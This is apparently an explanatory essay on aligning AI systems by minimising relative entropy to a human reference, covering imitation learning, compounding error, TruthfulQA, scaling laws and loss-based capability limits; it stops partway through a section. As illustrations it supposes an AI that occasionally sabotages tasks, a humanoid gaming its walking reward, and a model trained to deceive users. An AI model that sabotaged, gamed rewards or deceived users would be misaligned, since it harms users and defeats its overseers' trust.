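# Relative Entropy to a Human Reference as an Alignment Objective

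## What does it mean to align a system by minimising relative entropy to a human reference?

Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and it is now a standard tool in statistics and machine learning. One proposal in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend or would want, is to minimise the relative entropy between an AI system's distribution and one taken from humans, called the human reference. The reference could be, for example, how often people take each possible action in some situation. The system is then adjusted until its own distribution is as close to the reference as possible.

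*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes alignment as a guarantee that a system will produce outcomes its user intends or prefers, without side effects such as deception. A common approach is to train the system towards a high reward, which is a number scoring an action or an outcome. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

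To align a system using a reward, somebody has to specify that reward correctly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, warn that a reward that differs from what its designers want, even rarely, can lead to very bad behaviour. In one of their milder examples, researchers rewarded a simulated humanoid for walking, and it ended up moving in a crazy way that scored well.

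A human reference seems to avoid this problem. Nobody has to write down a goal, because people's behaviour supplies the target, and records of that behaviour exist in enormous quantities. According to Zeng and colleagues, for instance, Meta's language model Llama 3 learned from more than 15 trillion tokens of text collected from the internet. There is also a safety argument. If a system stays close to human behaviour in the right sense, it will almost never do things that people almost never do. Cohen and colleagues describe staying close to a familiar policy as a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophe, although it means giving up the policies that score best.

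Someone still has to choose by hand what to compare and which humans to compare it with. They also have to choose the order of the two distributions in the formula, which makes a large difference.

### The measure

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to 1. Suppose that people who are asked to help with a task do so with probability 0.7, decline with probability 0.299 and sabotage the task with probability 0.001. The numbers are invented, but the pattern of two ordinary responses and a rare, awful one is plausible. Now take an AI system that helps with probability 0.9, declines with probability 0.1 and never sabotages. How far is the system's distribution from the human one?

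The calculation starts from the surprise of each outcome, which is -log p for an outcome with probability p. Surprise is zero for an outcome that is certain and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The surprise of seeing a person help is 0.36 nats, and the surprise of seeing a person sabotage is 6.9 nats.

Entropy is the average surprise of somebody who knows the true probabilities. For the human reference it is about 0.618 nats. With three possible responses, entropy ranges from zero, for an agent that always gives the same response, to 1.10 nats, for an agent that picks each response with equal probability.

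Cross-entropy is the average surprise of somebody who has the wrong probabilities in mind. An observer who watches the AI system while expecting human frequencies has an average surprise of 0.442 nats. An observer who knew the system's own frequencies would average only 0.325, which is the system's entropy. The difference, 0.117 nats, is the relative entropy. In general, if P is the distribution that produces the outcomes and Q is the one the observer has in mind,

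D(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)] = cross-entropy − entropy of P.

In *Q&A 2*, part of a lecture course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert explains the same quantity in terms of code length. An efficient code gives short codewords to common outcomes, and D(P‖Q) is the average extra length that results from encoding data from P with a code built for Q instead of one built for P. The code built for P has the shortest average length, so D(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution.

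It can also be infinite. By the convention in TU Berlin's *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)*, an outcome that never happens under P contributes nothing, whatever Q is, while an outcome that can happen under P and has probability zero under Q makes the whole sum infinite. For the running example this gives very different answers in the two directions:

| Response | Human reference | AI system | Contribution to D(system‖human) | Contribution to D(human‖system) |
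|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2262 | −0.1759 |
| Decline | 0.299 | 0.1 | −0.1095 | 0.3275 |
| Sabotage | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Total (nats) | | | 0.117 | infinite |

The reverse divergence, D(system‖human), is averaged over what the system does, while the forward divergence, D(human‖system), is averaged over what humans do. The forward divergence is infinite for a system that never sabotages, because humans sometimes do.

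Cohen and colleagues read relative entropy as expected evidence, which explains where the infinity comes from. An observer sees a series of independent responses and has to guess whether a human or the system is producing them. If it is the system, each response shifts the odds towards the right answer by 0.117 nats on average. Ten responses typically multiply the odds by about 3, and a hundred by more than 100,000. If it is a human, the human will eventually sabotage something, and the observer will then be certain that it was not the system, because the system never does. The relative entropy is infinite because of that certainty, regardless of how bad sabotage is. A system that never typed a semicolon would be infinitely far from human writers for the same reason.

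The forward divergence is infinite only when the system's probability of sabotage is exactly zero. A system that sabotaged one time in a million, and otherwise behaved like the one in the table, would have a forward divergence of 0.158 nats. In either direction, the divergence is zero only when the system matches the reference exactly, which here means sabotaging one time in a thousand.

Minimising the forward divergence is easier than the formula might suggest. Changing the system doesn't change the entropy of the human data, so any change that lowers the cross-entropy lowers the relative entropy by the same amount. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) applies this to the Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network whose units are each either on or off. The strength of the connection between two units should go up if the units agree more often in the data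 than under the machine's own distribution, and down if they agree less often. Learning stops when they agree equally often in both. The procedure doesn't require anyone to specify what the data are for or whether they are any good, which is both its attraction and the main concern about it.

### Why it is not a distance

Lambert notes that people who train language models often say "KL distance" as shorthand for how much a model has changed. KL divergence is not a distance, and the ways it differs from one matter for alignment.

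Relative entropy is asymmetric, as the table shows. Training a system to imitate people reduces the forward divergence, while a KL penalty, a term that developers subtract from a reward to keep a system near some reference policy, limits the reverse divergence. Papers also differ in which direction they call "forward". Zeng and colleagues use it for the divergence of a policy from its default policy, which is the reverse divergence here, so it is safer to check which distribution comes first than to trust the label.

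Relative entropy also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, suppose three agents can only help or decline, and they help with probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The divergence of the 0.5 agent from the 0.25 agent is 0.144 nats, and that of the 0.25 agent from the 0.1 agent is 0.092 nats. The divergence of the 0.5 agent from the 0.1 agent is 0.511 nats, more than twice the sum of the other two.

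This matters because developers have only a model of the human distribution, and an AI system can be close to a good model of people without being close to the people themselves. Suppose some trusted people never sabotage, and a model of them gives sabotage a probability of 0.001 but gets the balance of helping and declining exactly right. The divergence of the trusted people from the model is then about 0.001 nats. If an AI system copies the model perfectly, its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the trusted people is infinite because it sometimes sabotages and they never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the first two divergences are. Their proof combines the triangle problem with the asymmetry, since it uses the divergence of the trusted people from the model, while the triangle inequality would need the divergence of the model from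 the trusted people.

Finally, both distributions have to range over the same set of outcomes. The relative entropy between a person's keystrokes and a robot's motor commands is undefined until somebody translates one into the other or describes both in common terms. It also matters how finely the outcomes are divided. Suppose a researcher records only whether the agent helped, so that declining and sabotaging both count as "did not help". In the running example, the reverse divergence barely changes, from 0.117 to 0.116 nats, but the forward divergence drops from infinity to 0.154 nats, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Merging outcomes can lower relative entropy or leave it unchanged but never raise it, so a small divergence over coarse categories is compatible with a very large one over finer ones.

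### Sequences of actions

Real systems act many times, and each action affects what comes next. Relative entropy is unusually well suited to this because the total divergence over a sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives a short proof for an agent that acts over a fixed number of turns. The probability of a complete sequence of situations and actions is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each new situation. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the sequence's probability under one policy is divided by its probability under the other. Taking the logarithm of this ratio gives a sum with one term per action, and averaging that sum gives the result. It is a special case of the chain rule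 for relative entropy, which *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) uses in control engineering to derive a controller from recorded examples. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the same identity for language-model agents, where the sum runs only over tokens that the model generates.

The expected divergence is an average over the situations that the first distribution leads to. Suppose the system in the running example faces a second decision afterwards, and that its reverse divergence at that decision is 0.05 nats if it has helped and 0.4 nats if it has declined. It helps nine times in ten, so the total is 0.117 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 0.202 nats. A situation that the system never gets into adds nothing to its reverse divergence, however strangely it would behave there. The forward divergence averages over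 the situations humans get into, so it doesn't measure the system's conduct anywhere else.

Total relative entropy also grows with the number of actions. A gap of 0.117 nats per action adds up to 117 nats over a thousand independent decisions, so a gap that looks tiny for a single response may be large over a working day. Readers need to know what span a figure such as "within 10 nats" of a reference covers.

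The cancellation also depends on both policies facing the same environment dynamics, which *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* lists among its assumptions. This assumption may fail when the reference is human, because people may well answer a machine differently from how they would answer a colleague. If they do, the environment's factors no longer cancel, and the divergence between the two histories includes a part that per-action comparisons cannot measure.

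### What to compare

The examples so far compare actions, which is the most natural choice because training data record actions and a policy directly controls them. A developer can compare the probability of each action in each situation, the probabilities of whole sequences, or the overall share of time an agent spends in each situation taking each action. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), which trains language models from demonstrations, describes the last two, using a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

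Another option is to compare states of the world. People often care about the result, and a system might reach the same result as a competent person by quite different steps. *Don't argmax distribution match* (2022) proposes an agent that predicts how its actions will affect the future and chooses them to bring the distribution over future world states close to a desired distribution. The desired distribution comes from a reward function and gives higher-reward states more probability, so the proposal still needs a reward. A fully human version would use the distribution of states that people bring about, or the one they would like to see. Either is harder to estimate than a distribution over actions, because records of what somebody did are usually much better than records of everything that followed.

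The remaining option is to compare internal states, meaning whatever happens inside the system between input and action. This is appealing because two agents can act alike for very different reasons. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) shows that the mathematics allows it. Its framework puts sensory inputs, internal representations and actions into one joint distribution, and an agent acts and perceives by moving that distribution towards a target over the same variables. But that target expresses the agent's own preferences. A serious obstacle to using a human target instead is that both distributions must range over the same outcomes, so somebody would have to say which of a network's internal states corresponds to which human thought.

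### Which humans, and in what capacity

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) frames the underlying question as "alignment with what?" and lists instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as proposed answers. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) explains why the simplest of these fall short. Few researchers want a machine that follows instructions completely literally, and even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. Minimising relative entropy also requires the answer to be a distribution, which leaves roughly four candidates.

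Typical behaviour is what people actually do, in the proportions in which they do it. The probabilities in the running example, 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, are a reference of this kind, with sabotage included. Typical behaviour also includes people's mistakes and bad habits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* gives the example of clicking a link, which may neither benefit the person who clicks nor reflect their values.

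The behaviour of trusted people is the same sort of data from a narrower group. Cohen and colleagues suggest that even randomly sampled humans might count as trusted, if they can be relied on to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. Small changes in the group can have large effects on the divergence. If we remove the saboteurs from the running example and rescale, people help with probability 0.7007 and decline with probability 0.2993. This changes only one case in a thousand, but the AI system's forward divergence falls from infinity to 0.153 nats.

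Stated preferences are what people say they want from a system, which may be quite unlike what they do themselves. The standard data, as Zeng and colleagues describe them, consist of a prompt, two responses and a human judgement about which is better. Somebody has to convert these data into a distribution over actions. In the usual model, the odds of a rater preferring one response to another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If nine raters in ten prefer helping to declining, and none ever prefers sabotage, then making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward gives 0.9 for helping and 0.1 for declining. The AI system in the example matches this reference exactly, but is 0.117 nats from what people do. It is doubtful that raters who favoured helping by nine to one meant that the system should turn away one person in ten. *Beyond Preferences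 in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about those things but not the right target.

Idealised judgement is what people would choose if they knew more and had thought for longer, and it is probably closest to what most people hope an aligned system would follow. Even the form its distribution should take is unsettled. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) suggests that an AI should spread its credence over many value systems and revise it by the principle of minimum relative entropy, moving no further from its previous view than new moral data require. This uses relative entropy to control how fast a moral view changes rather than to match a human reference, and it still needs a starting distribution. Nobody can sample idealised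 judgements, so any such reference depends on someone's theory of what idealising would do. By contrast, trillions of tokens of typical behaviour already exist, and developers have been training systems to match them for years.

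## What does training a system to match human behaviour produce?

The standard way to match a system to recorded behaviour is maximum likelihood. Developers adjust the system to raise the probabilities it gives to the actions people took. This minimises the forward divergence, although nobody has to compute a relative entropy.

### From likelihood to forward divergence

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded responses in exactly the proportions of the running example: 700 people helped, 299 declined and one sabotaged the task. The likelihood of this record under a system Q is the product of the 1,000 probabilities that Q gives to the responses. Its logarithm, divided by 1,000, is

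0.7 log Q(help) + 0.299 log Q(decline) + 0.001 log Q(sabotage),

which is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed. Raising the likelihood therefore lowers the cross-entropy, and the forward divergence falls with it. For the system that helps nine times in ten and sabotages one time in a million, the average log-likelihood is −0.776, while a system that matches people exactly gets −0.618. The gap is the 0.158 nats of forward divergence worked out earlier. Over the whole record, it makes the data e^158 times likelier under the matching system.

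Real records are only a sample of human behaviour, though, and maximum likelihood strictly minimises the divergence from that sample. If the developer has only 100 responses, there is a 90% chance that none of them is a sabotage. In that case, the system with the highest likelihood never sabotages, so its forward divergence from the people who supplied the data is infinite. A large network can also come close to its sample by memorising it, and Zeng and colleagues say that researchers commonly understand predicting training text as memorisation. Developers therefore measure the cross-entropy on held-out data, which the system never saw in training.

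Pretraining applies this procedure to text and produces a base model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and the developer looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that was 0.1, the word contributes 2.3 nats. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy, which practitioners also call the loss or the log-perplexity. Its exponential is the perplexity, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because divergences add up along a sequence, lowering the loss on each token brings the model's distribution over whole documents closer to that of human writers.

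Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next and uses the same formula, but the data are now prompts paired with good responses. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, someone asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the demonstration is a polite apology with a reasonable explanation. Training on such pairs minimises the forward divergence from the demonstrators' policy, averaged over the prompts that the developer chose. The reference has changed from everyone who writes on the internet to a small group of people trying to respond well. Zeng and colleagues note that a strong model such as GPT-4 may write the demonstrations instead, in which case the reference isn't human.

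With enough data and a flexible enough system, either training stage would produce a system that takes each action, including sabotage, as often as the human reference does.

### Staying close to an unknown expert

A corpus of text has millions of authors, and a model that has read the start of a page doesn't know which of them wrote it. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, studied a general version of this problem. There is a set of experts, each suited to one environment, and an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. If it knew, it could copy the right expert. Since it doesn't, Ortega and Braun have it choose the distribution Q that minimises the average forward divergence,

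sum over experts m of w(m) D(P_m‖Q),

where P_m is the behaviour of expert m and w(m) is the probability that m is the right one.

The solution is the mixture M, which gives each sequence the weighted average of the probabilities that the experts give it. This is because, for any Q, the sum above equals the experts' average divergence from M plus D(M‖Q). Q affects only the last term, which is zero when Q equals M. For an agent that only observes, this is ordinary Bayesian prediction, in which experts who predicted the past well gain weight.

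Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, points out that an agent must also update differently on its outputs than on its inputs, and uses a theory of causality to handle both. For example, suppose a self-driving car starts up on an empty road and gives equal probability to being in Britain and being in France. The British expert keeps left 99.9% of the time, and the French expert keeps right just as reliably, so a mixture of the two is equally likely to pick either side. If the mixture picks the left, and the car treats that choice like something it watched an expert do, its probability of being in Britain jumps to 99.9%, although it has learned nothing about where it is.

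The Bayesian control rule, which Ortega and Braun derive from their principle, avoids this. Because the agent chose its past actions itself, it treats them as interventions and not as evidence about which expert is right. Each expert's weight is proportional to its starting weight times the probabilities it gave to what the agent has observed. The agent then picks an expert at random according to the weights and does what that expert would do. The car's weights stay at one half until it sees another vehicle. If that vehicle is on the right, France's weight rises to 0.999, and the car keeps right with probability 0.998.

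Ortega and Braun prove that the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert under what they call mild assumptions. Roughly, early bad luck must never permanently rule out the right expert, and any experts the agent cannot distinguish through experience must act alike. A head-on collision in the first minute would violate the first assumption. In his thesis, Ortega describes the result more cautiously, as covering "a very restricted case".

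The car also never pulls over to look for a road sign, because both experts know which country they are in and so never do this themselves. An imitator copies people who had information it lacks, and their behaviour doesn't include a good way to cope without that information.

Language models face both difficulties. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes how a model can draw false conclusions by treating its own output as evidence. After guessing at an answer, it may continue as though a well-informed author had written the guess. The paper shows that training can teach a model to treat its own actions correctly, but only if an expert corrects those actions. Ordinary records of human behaviour don't contain such corrections.

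### How small errors grow over long sequences

Even with a single, known expert, an imitator makes some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to situations the expert never encountered. Suppose the imitator departs from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, the task lasts T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the imitator's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT².

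In a task of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per task, but the bound allows 10. One way to reach 10 is for all the errors to fall on the first step, so that the imitator goes wrong there with probability 0.1. It is then in a situation that the training data don't cover, and it may do badly for all 100 steps. At the same error rate, the bound for a 1,000-step task allows failure at every step.

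As a remedy, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) let the imitator act, asked the expert what to do in the situations that came up, and added the answers to the training data. The total loss then grows roughly in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from a single mistake with little extra loss. But this requires an expert who will keep answering, and most people whose writing makes up the body of human text are not available to do so.

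Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain likelihood training works better than its reputation suggests. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and let D be the forward relative entropy between expert and imitator over a complete sequence. The probability that the imitator ever departs from the expert is then at most 1 − e^(−D), which is less than D. If D is 0.1 nats, the imitator completes the task without departing from the expert at least 90% of the time. If departing can lose at most R in one task, the expected loss is at most R times D.

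This alone doesn't beat the quadratic bound, because D normally grows with the number of steps, and R may too. The improvement comes from estimating how large the errors will be after training. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so if the imitator uses one policy throughout, its error per step falls as they get longer, which cancels the effect of having more steps. With n demonstrations and a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's, the chance of ever departing from the expert is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by n, whatever T is. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, that is around 1.4%, up to a constant factor. The loss then grows with the length of the task only if more can be lost in a longer task.

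People fit these assumptions imperfectly. They don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and for variable experts the guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Probably no network can represent a human policy exactly, either. For machines that move continuously, like robot arms, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when a smooth imitator copies a smooth expert, its error in use can be exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the expert's data. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves.

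So compounding error seems to be a risk but not inevitable. It is mild for a well-fitted model choosing among discrete tokens, but could be severe for a poorly fitted model or a robot.

### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting human text can require far more than human ability. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, which is much harder. The results section of a scientific paper is a less artificial example. The researchers only had to run the experiment and record what happened, while a perfect predictor would have to work out the results in advance.

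People are bad at predicting the next token of a text. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a model far below them at nearly any useful work. A system trained on human text therefore need not level off at human ability.

Whether the extra ability shows up in behaviour depends on how people use the system. If asked for a new list of primes and their products, a system that perfectly matched human authors could pick the primes first, as the authors did. It would need to factor only if someone else supplied the product in a context that looked like one of those lists. If the context looked like a schoolchild's homework, it would get the factors wrong about as often as schoolchildren do. Yudkowsky's argument is also about what would lower the loss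 in the limit. How much of this ability a real training run produces is an empirical question, and lists of primes and their products make up a tiny share of any model's loss.

An imitator can also surpass the people it imitates in a simpler way. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When the network almost always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it performed at a rating of about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than any one player's move. But human players vary in the moves they choose, so the network gained its extra skill by no longer matching the human distribution.

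In *Against Mimicry*, Christiano (2015) raises a problem with agents that predict what their user would do and then do it, a design that looks simple and fairly safe. Machines and people have different abilities, so a machine that is superhuman at some things may be unable to match people at others. When an exact match is impossible, the nearest match isn't obviously any good.

This problem is serious under the forward divergence, which can lead a robot to start a job it cannot finish. Suppose a skilled owner with a faulty engine strips and rebuilds it nine times in ten, and otherwise calls a mechanic. A robot that can strip the engine but cannot rebuild it should call the mechanic. But the forward divergence weights each step by how often the owner reaches it, so the robot cannot reduce the terms for the rebuilding steps by avoiding the job. It minimises the total by stripping the engine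 nine times in ten and then imitating the owner's rebuilding as closely as it can, even though it will fail to put the engine back together.

### Falsehoods copied from human text

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether language models copy false beliefs from human text. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and finance. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Human text contains many confident warnings that this causes arthritis, so a model that matches human text will sometimes give the same false warning.

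The best model that Lin, Hilton and Evans tested, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a helpful prompt, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with a human baseline of 94%. The 58% probably understates how truthful the model was, because they selected many of the questions by discarding ones that it answered correctly. Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in one family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The larger models were learning human text more accurately, including its errors. They did better on ordinary trivia questions with a similar form, which suggests that size wasn't making them worse at answering questions in general.

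The trend with size didn't last. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared two of DeepMind's base models, Gopher and Chinchilla, on a multiple-choice version of the test. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it predicts text better. It got 43.6% right to Gopher's 29.5%, and 66.7% to 43.7% when the prompt included ten worked examples. This is what one would expect from a mixture of experts, because good examples are evidence that the author is careful, and a model that has learned human text well can draw more from that evidence. A closer match to human text can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on whose writing the prompt resembles.

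Later gains on TruthfulQA came largely from training that goes beyond imitation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than its predecessor, but improved greatly after training on human feedback. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could get about 80% of the answers right on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, and some of the test's creators released a corrected version. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest, but it still clearly shows that likelihood training rewards a falsehood whenever people are likely to write it.

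### The unknown entropy of human text

Even if a lower divergence meant better alignment, developers couldn't measure it directly. They can measure cross-entropy on held-out text, but that includes the entropy of the text itself, which no predictor could remove, and nobody knows how large that is. Shannon (1951) had people guess the next letter of a passage, and could only narrow the entropy of printed English to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

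Scaling laws offer an indirect route. These are formulas fitted to the losses of many models of different sizes. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, proposed reading the part of the loss that never goes away as the entropy of the data, and the part that shrinks as the forward divergence. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to over 400 language models:

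loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D, in this formula only, is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fractions come to about 0.08 and 0.16. Its estimated forward divergence from human text is therefore about 0.25 nats per token, out of a total loss of 1.94.

That estimate is sensitive to how the formula is fitted. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the same formula to data recovered from the original paper's plots and got a constant of 1.82 (*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, 2024). With their numbers, Chinchilla's divergence is about 0.16 nats per token, more than a third below the earlier estimate for the same model and text.

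The constant is probably also too high in principle. In the earlier example of the list of primes, the primes are no longer uncertain once the product is on the page, so their entropy is almost zero. But if no practical model can factor the product, the loss on those tokens stays high at every model size trained so far, and the fitted constant includes that loss as if it were entropy. The formula therefore estimates the distance to the best model of a similar kind, which may be much less than the distance to the people.

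Comparing models avoids this problem if they use the same tokens and the same test text, because the entropy cancels and the difference between their losses equals the difference between their forward divergences. The loss is therefore a good way to track progress, but it doesn't show what a model has improved at.

### Alignment or capability?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI methods as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposes perplexity as a shared measure of how capable models are becoming. Kaplan (2026) summarises the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached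 a given milestone. On this view, a low divergence from the people who wrote the test data is a reason for caution.

The post included figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats per token a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before that date and 14% a year after it.

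Explanations for the change differ. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that it fits what was already public: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. It considers this possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. It also cautions that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. Without that correction, comparisons between the earliest models and the rest would be unreliable.

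The choice of test text, OpenAI's own internal code, matters more for alignment. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, explains that the staff use this code because it isn't public, so the models cannot have memorised it. They joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). The code is a sensible choice for measuring capability, but a programmer's next line reveals very little about how people treat each other, and some of the code may not be human work at all. A low loss on it shows that a model can predict competent programming, but is very little evidence of whether the model would lie to the programmer.

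Kaplan, the chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, replied on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve and some objections. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model on rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison behind the first objection, between OpenAI's losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

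| Model | Pretraining loss (nats per token) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores below o1 and o3. Its advantage of about 0.027 nats per token adds up to 27 nats over a thousand tokens, but reinforcement learning made a bigger difference to ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with near-identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

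Neither laboratory treats a lower loss as evidence that a model is better behaved. The loss is measured on the base model and doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning, which, according to Kaplan, teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two companies could start from the same base model, train one copy to be honest and the other to deceive its users, and report the same pretraining loss. To learn anything about alignment from a divergence, a developer would have to measure the finished system on held-out records of how suitable people behaved in situations where behaving well was difficult.

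## What happens when the comparison is between states of the world or internal states?

Matching the states of the world a system brings about to a target distribution differs from ordinary goal-seeking only by an entropy term, which can matter a great deal. Matching a system's internal states to a person's is much harder to define.

### Every utility function is a target distribution

A utility function gives each state of the world x a number u(x), which is higher for better states. An agent that maximises expected utility makes the average of u(x) as high as it can. To turn the utility function into a probability distribution, choose any positive number α and let

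q(x) = exp(αu(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(αu(x)) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of a state under q is then log Z − αu(x). If P is the distribution of states that the agent brings about, averaging this surprise over P gives

cross-entropy of P to q = log Z − α × (expected utility under P).

The agent's choices affect neither log Z nor α, so lowering this cross-entropy is the same as raising expected utility. Conversely, log q(x) can serve as a utility function for any target q. Because cross-entropy is entropy plus relative entropy, an agent that maximises expected utility minimises the sum of the unpredictability of the world it creates and the divergence of that world from the target.

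If there are infinitely many states, the conversion may not produce a proper distribution q. For example, if utility is the number of paperclips in existence and that number has no limit, Z is infinite. But differences in surprise between two states still make sense, and the agent needs only those.

In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, Ortega and Braun (2010) derive the same formula in the opposite direction, starting with how an agent behaves and looking for a utility function that fits. They require utilities to be real numbers, to add up over joint events (apart from a constant), and to be higher for more probable events. The only functions that qualify have the form a log p + b, where p is the event's probability and a is positive. The third requirement is doubtful for a human reference because it makes a common mistake more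 desirable than a rare success.

### A target that keeps patients ill

Relative entropy leaves out the entropy term, and a medical example shows the effect. Suppose patients with some disease now recover with probability 0.9, become disabled with probability 0.09 and die with probability 0.01. A developer uses these rates as the target for an AI system, which then discovers a treatment that cures everyone. The table compares four things the system could do. In the second and fourth rows, nine patients are still disabled for every one who dies.

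| Policy | Entropy | Relative entropy to target | Cross-entropy to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the current rates | 0.358 | 0 | 0.358 |
| Halve the harm, so that 95% recover | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.231 |
| Cure everyone | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Harm 26% of patients | 0.658 | 0.104 | 0.761 |

Cross-entropy ranks the policies as a doctor would. But a system that minimised relative entropy would copy the current rates. Out of 1,000 patients, it would leave 90 disabled and let 10 die when it could have cured them all. Harming 26% of patients is slightly closer to the target than curing everyone, because relative entropy penalises any departure from the target, including improvements. Swapping the two distributions would make things worse, since the target's divergence from a world without deaths is infinite.

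### Can the entropy term be made constant?

If the entropy were the same whatever the agent did, minimising relative entropy would be equivalent to maximising expected utility. A mathematical trick achieves this by adding variables to the description of the world.

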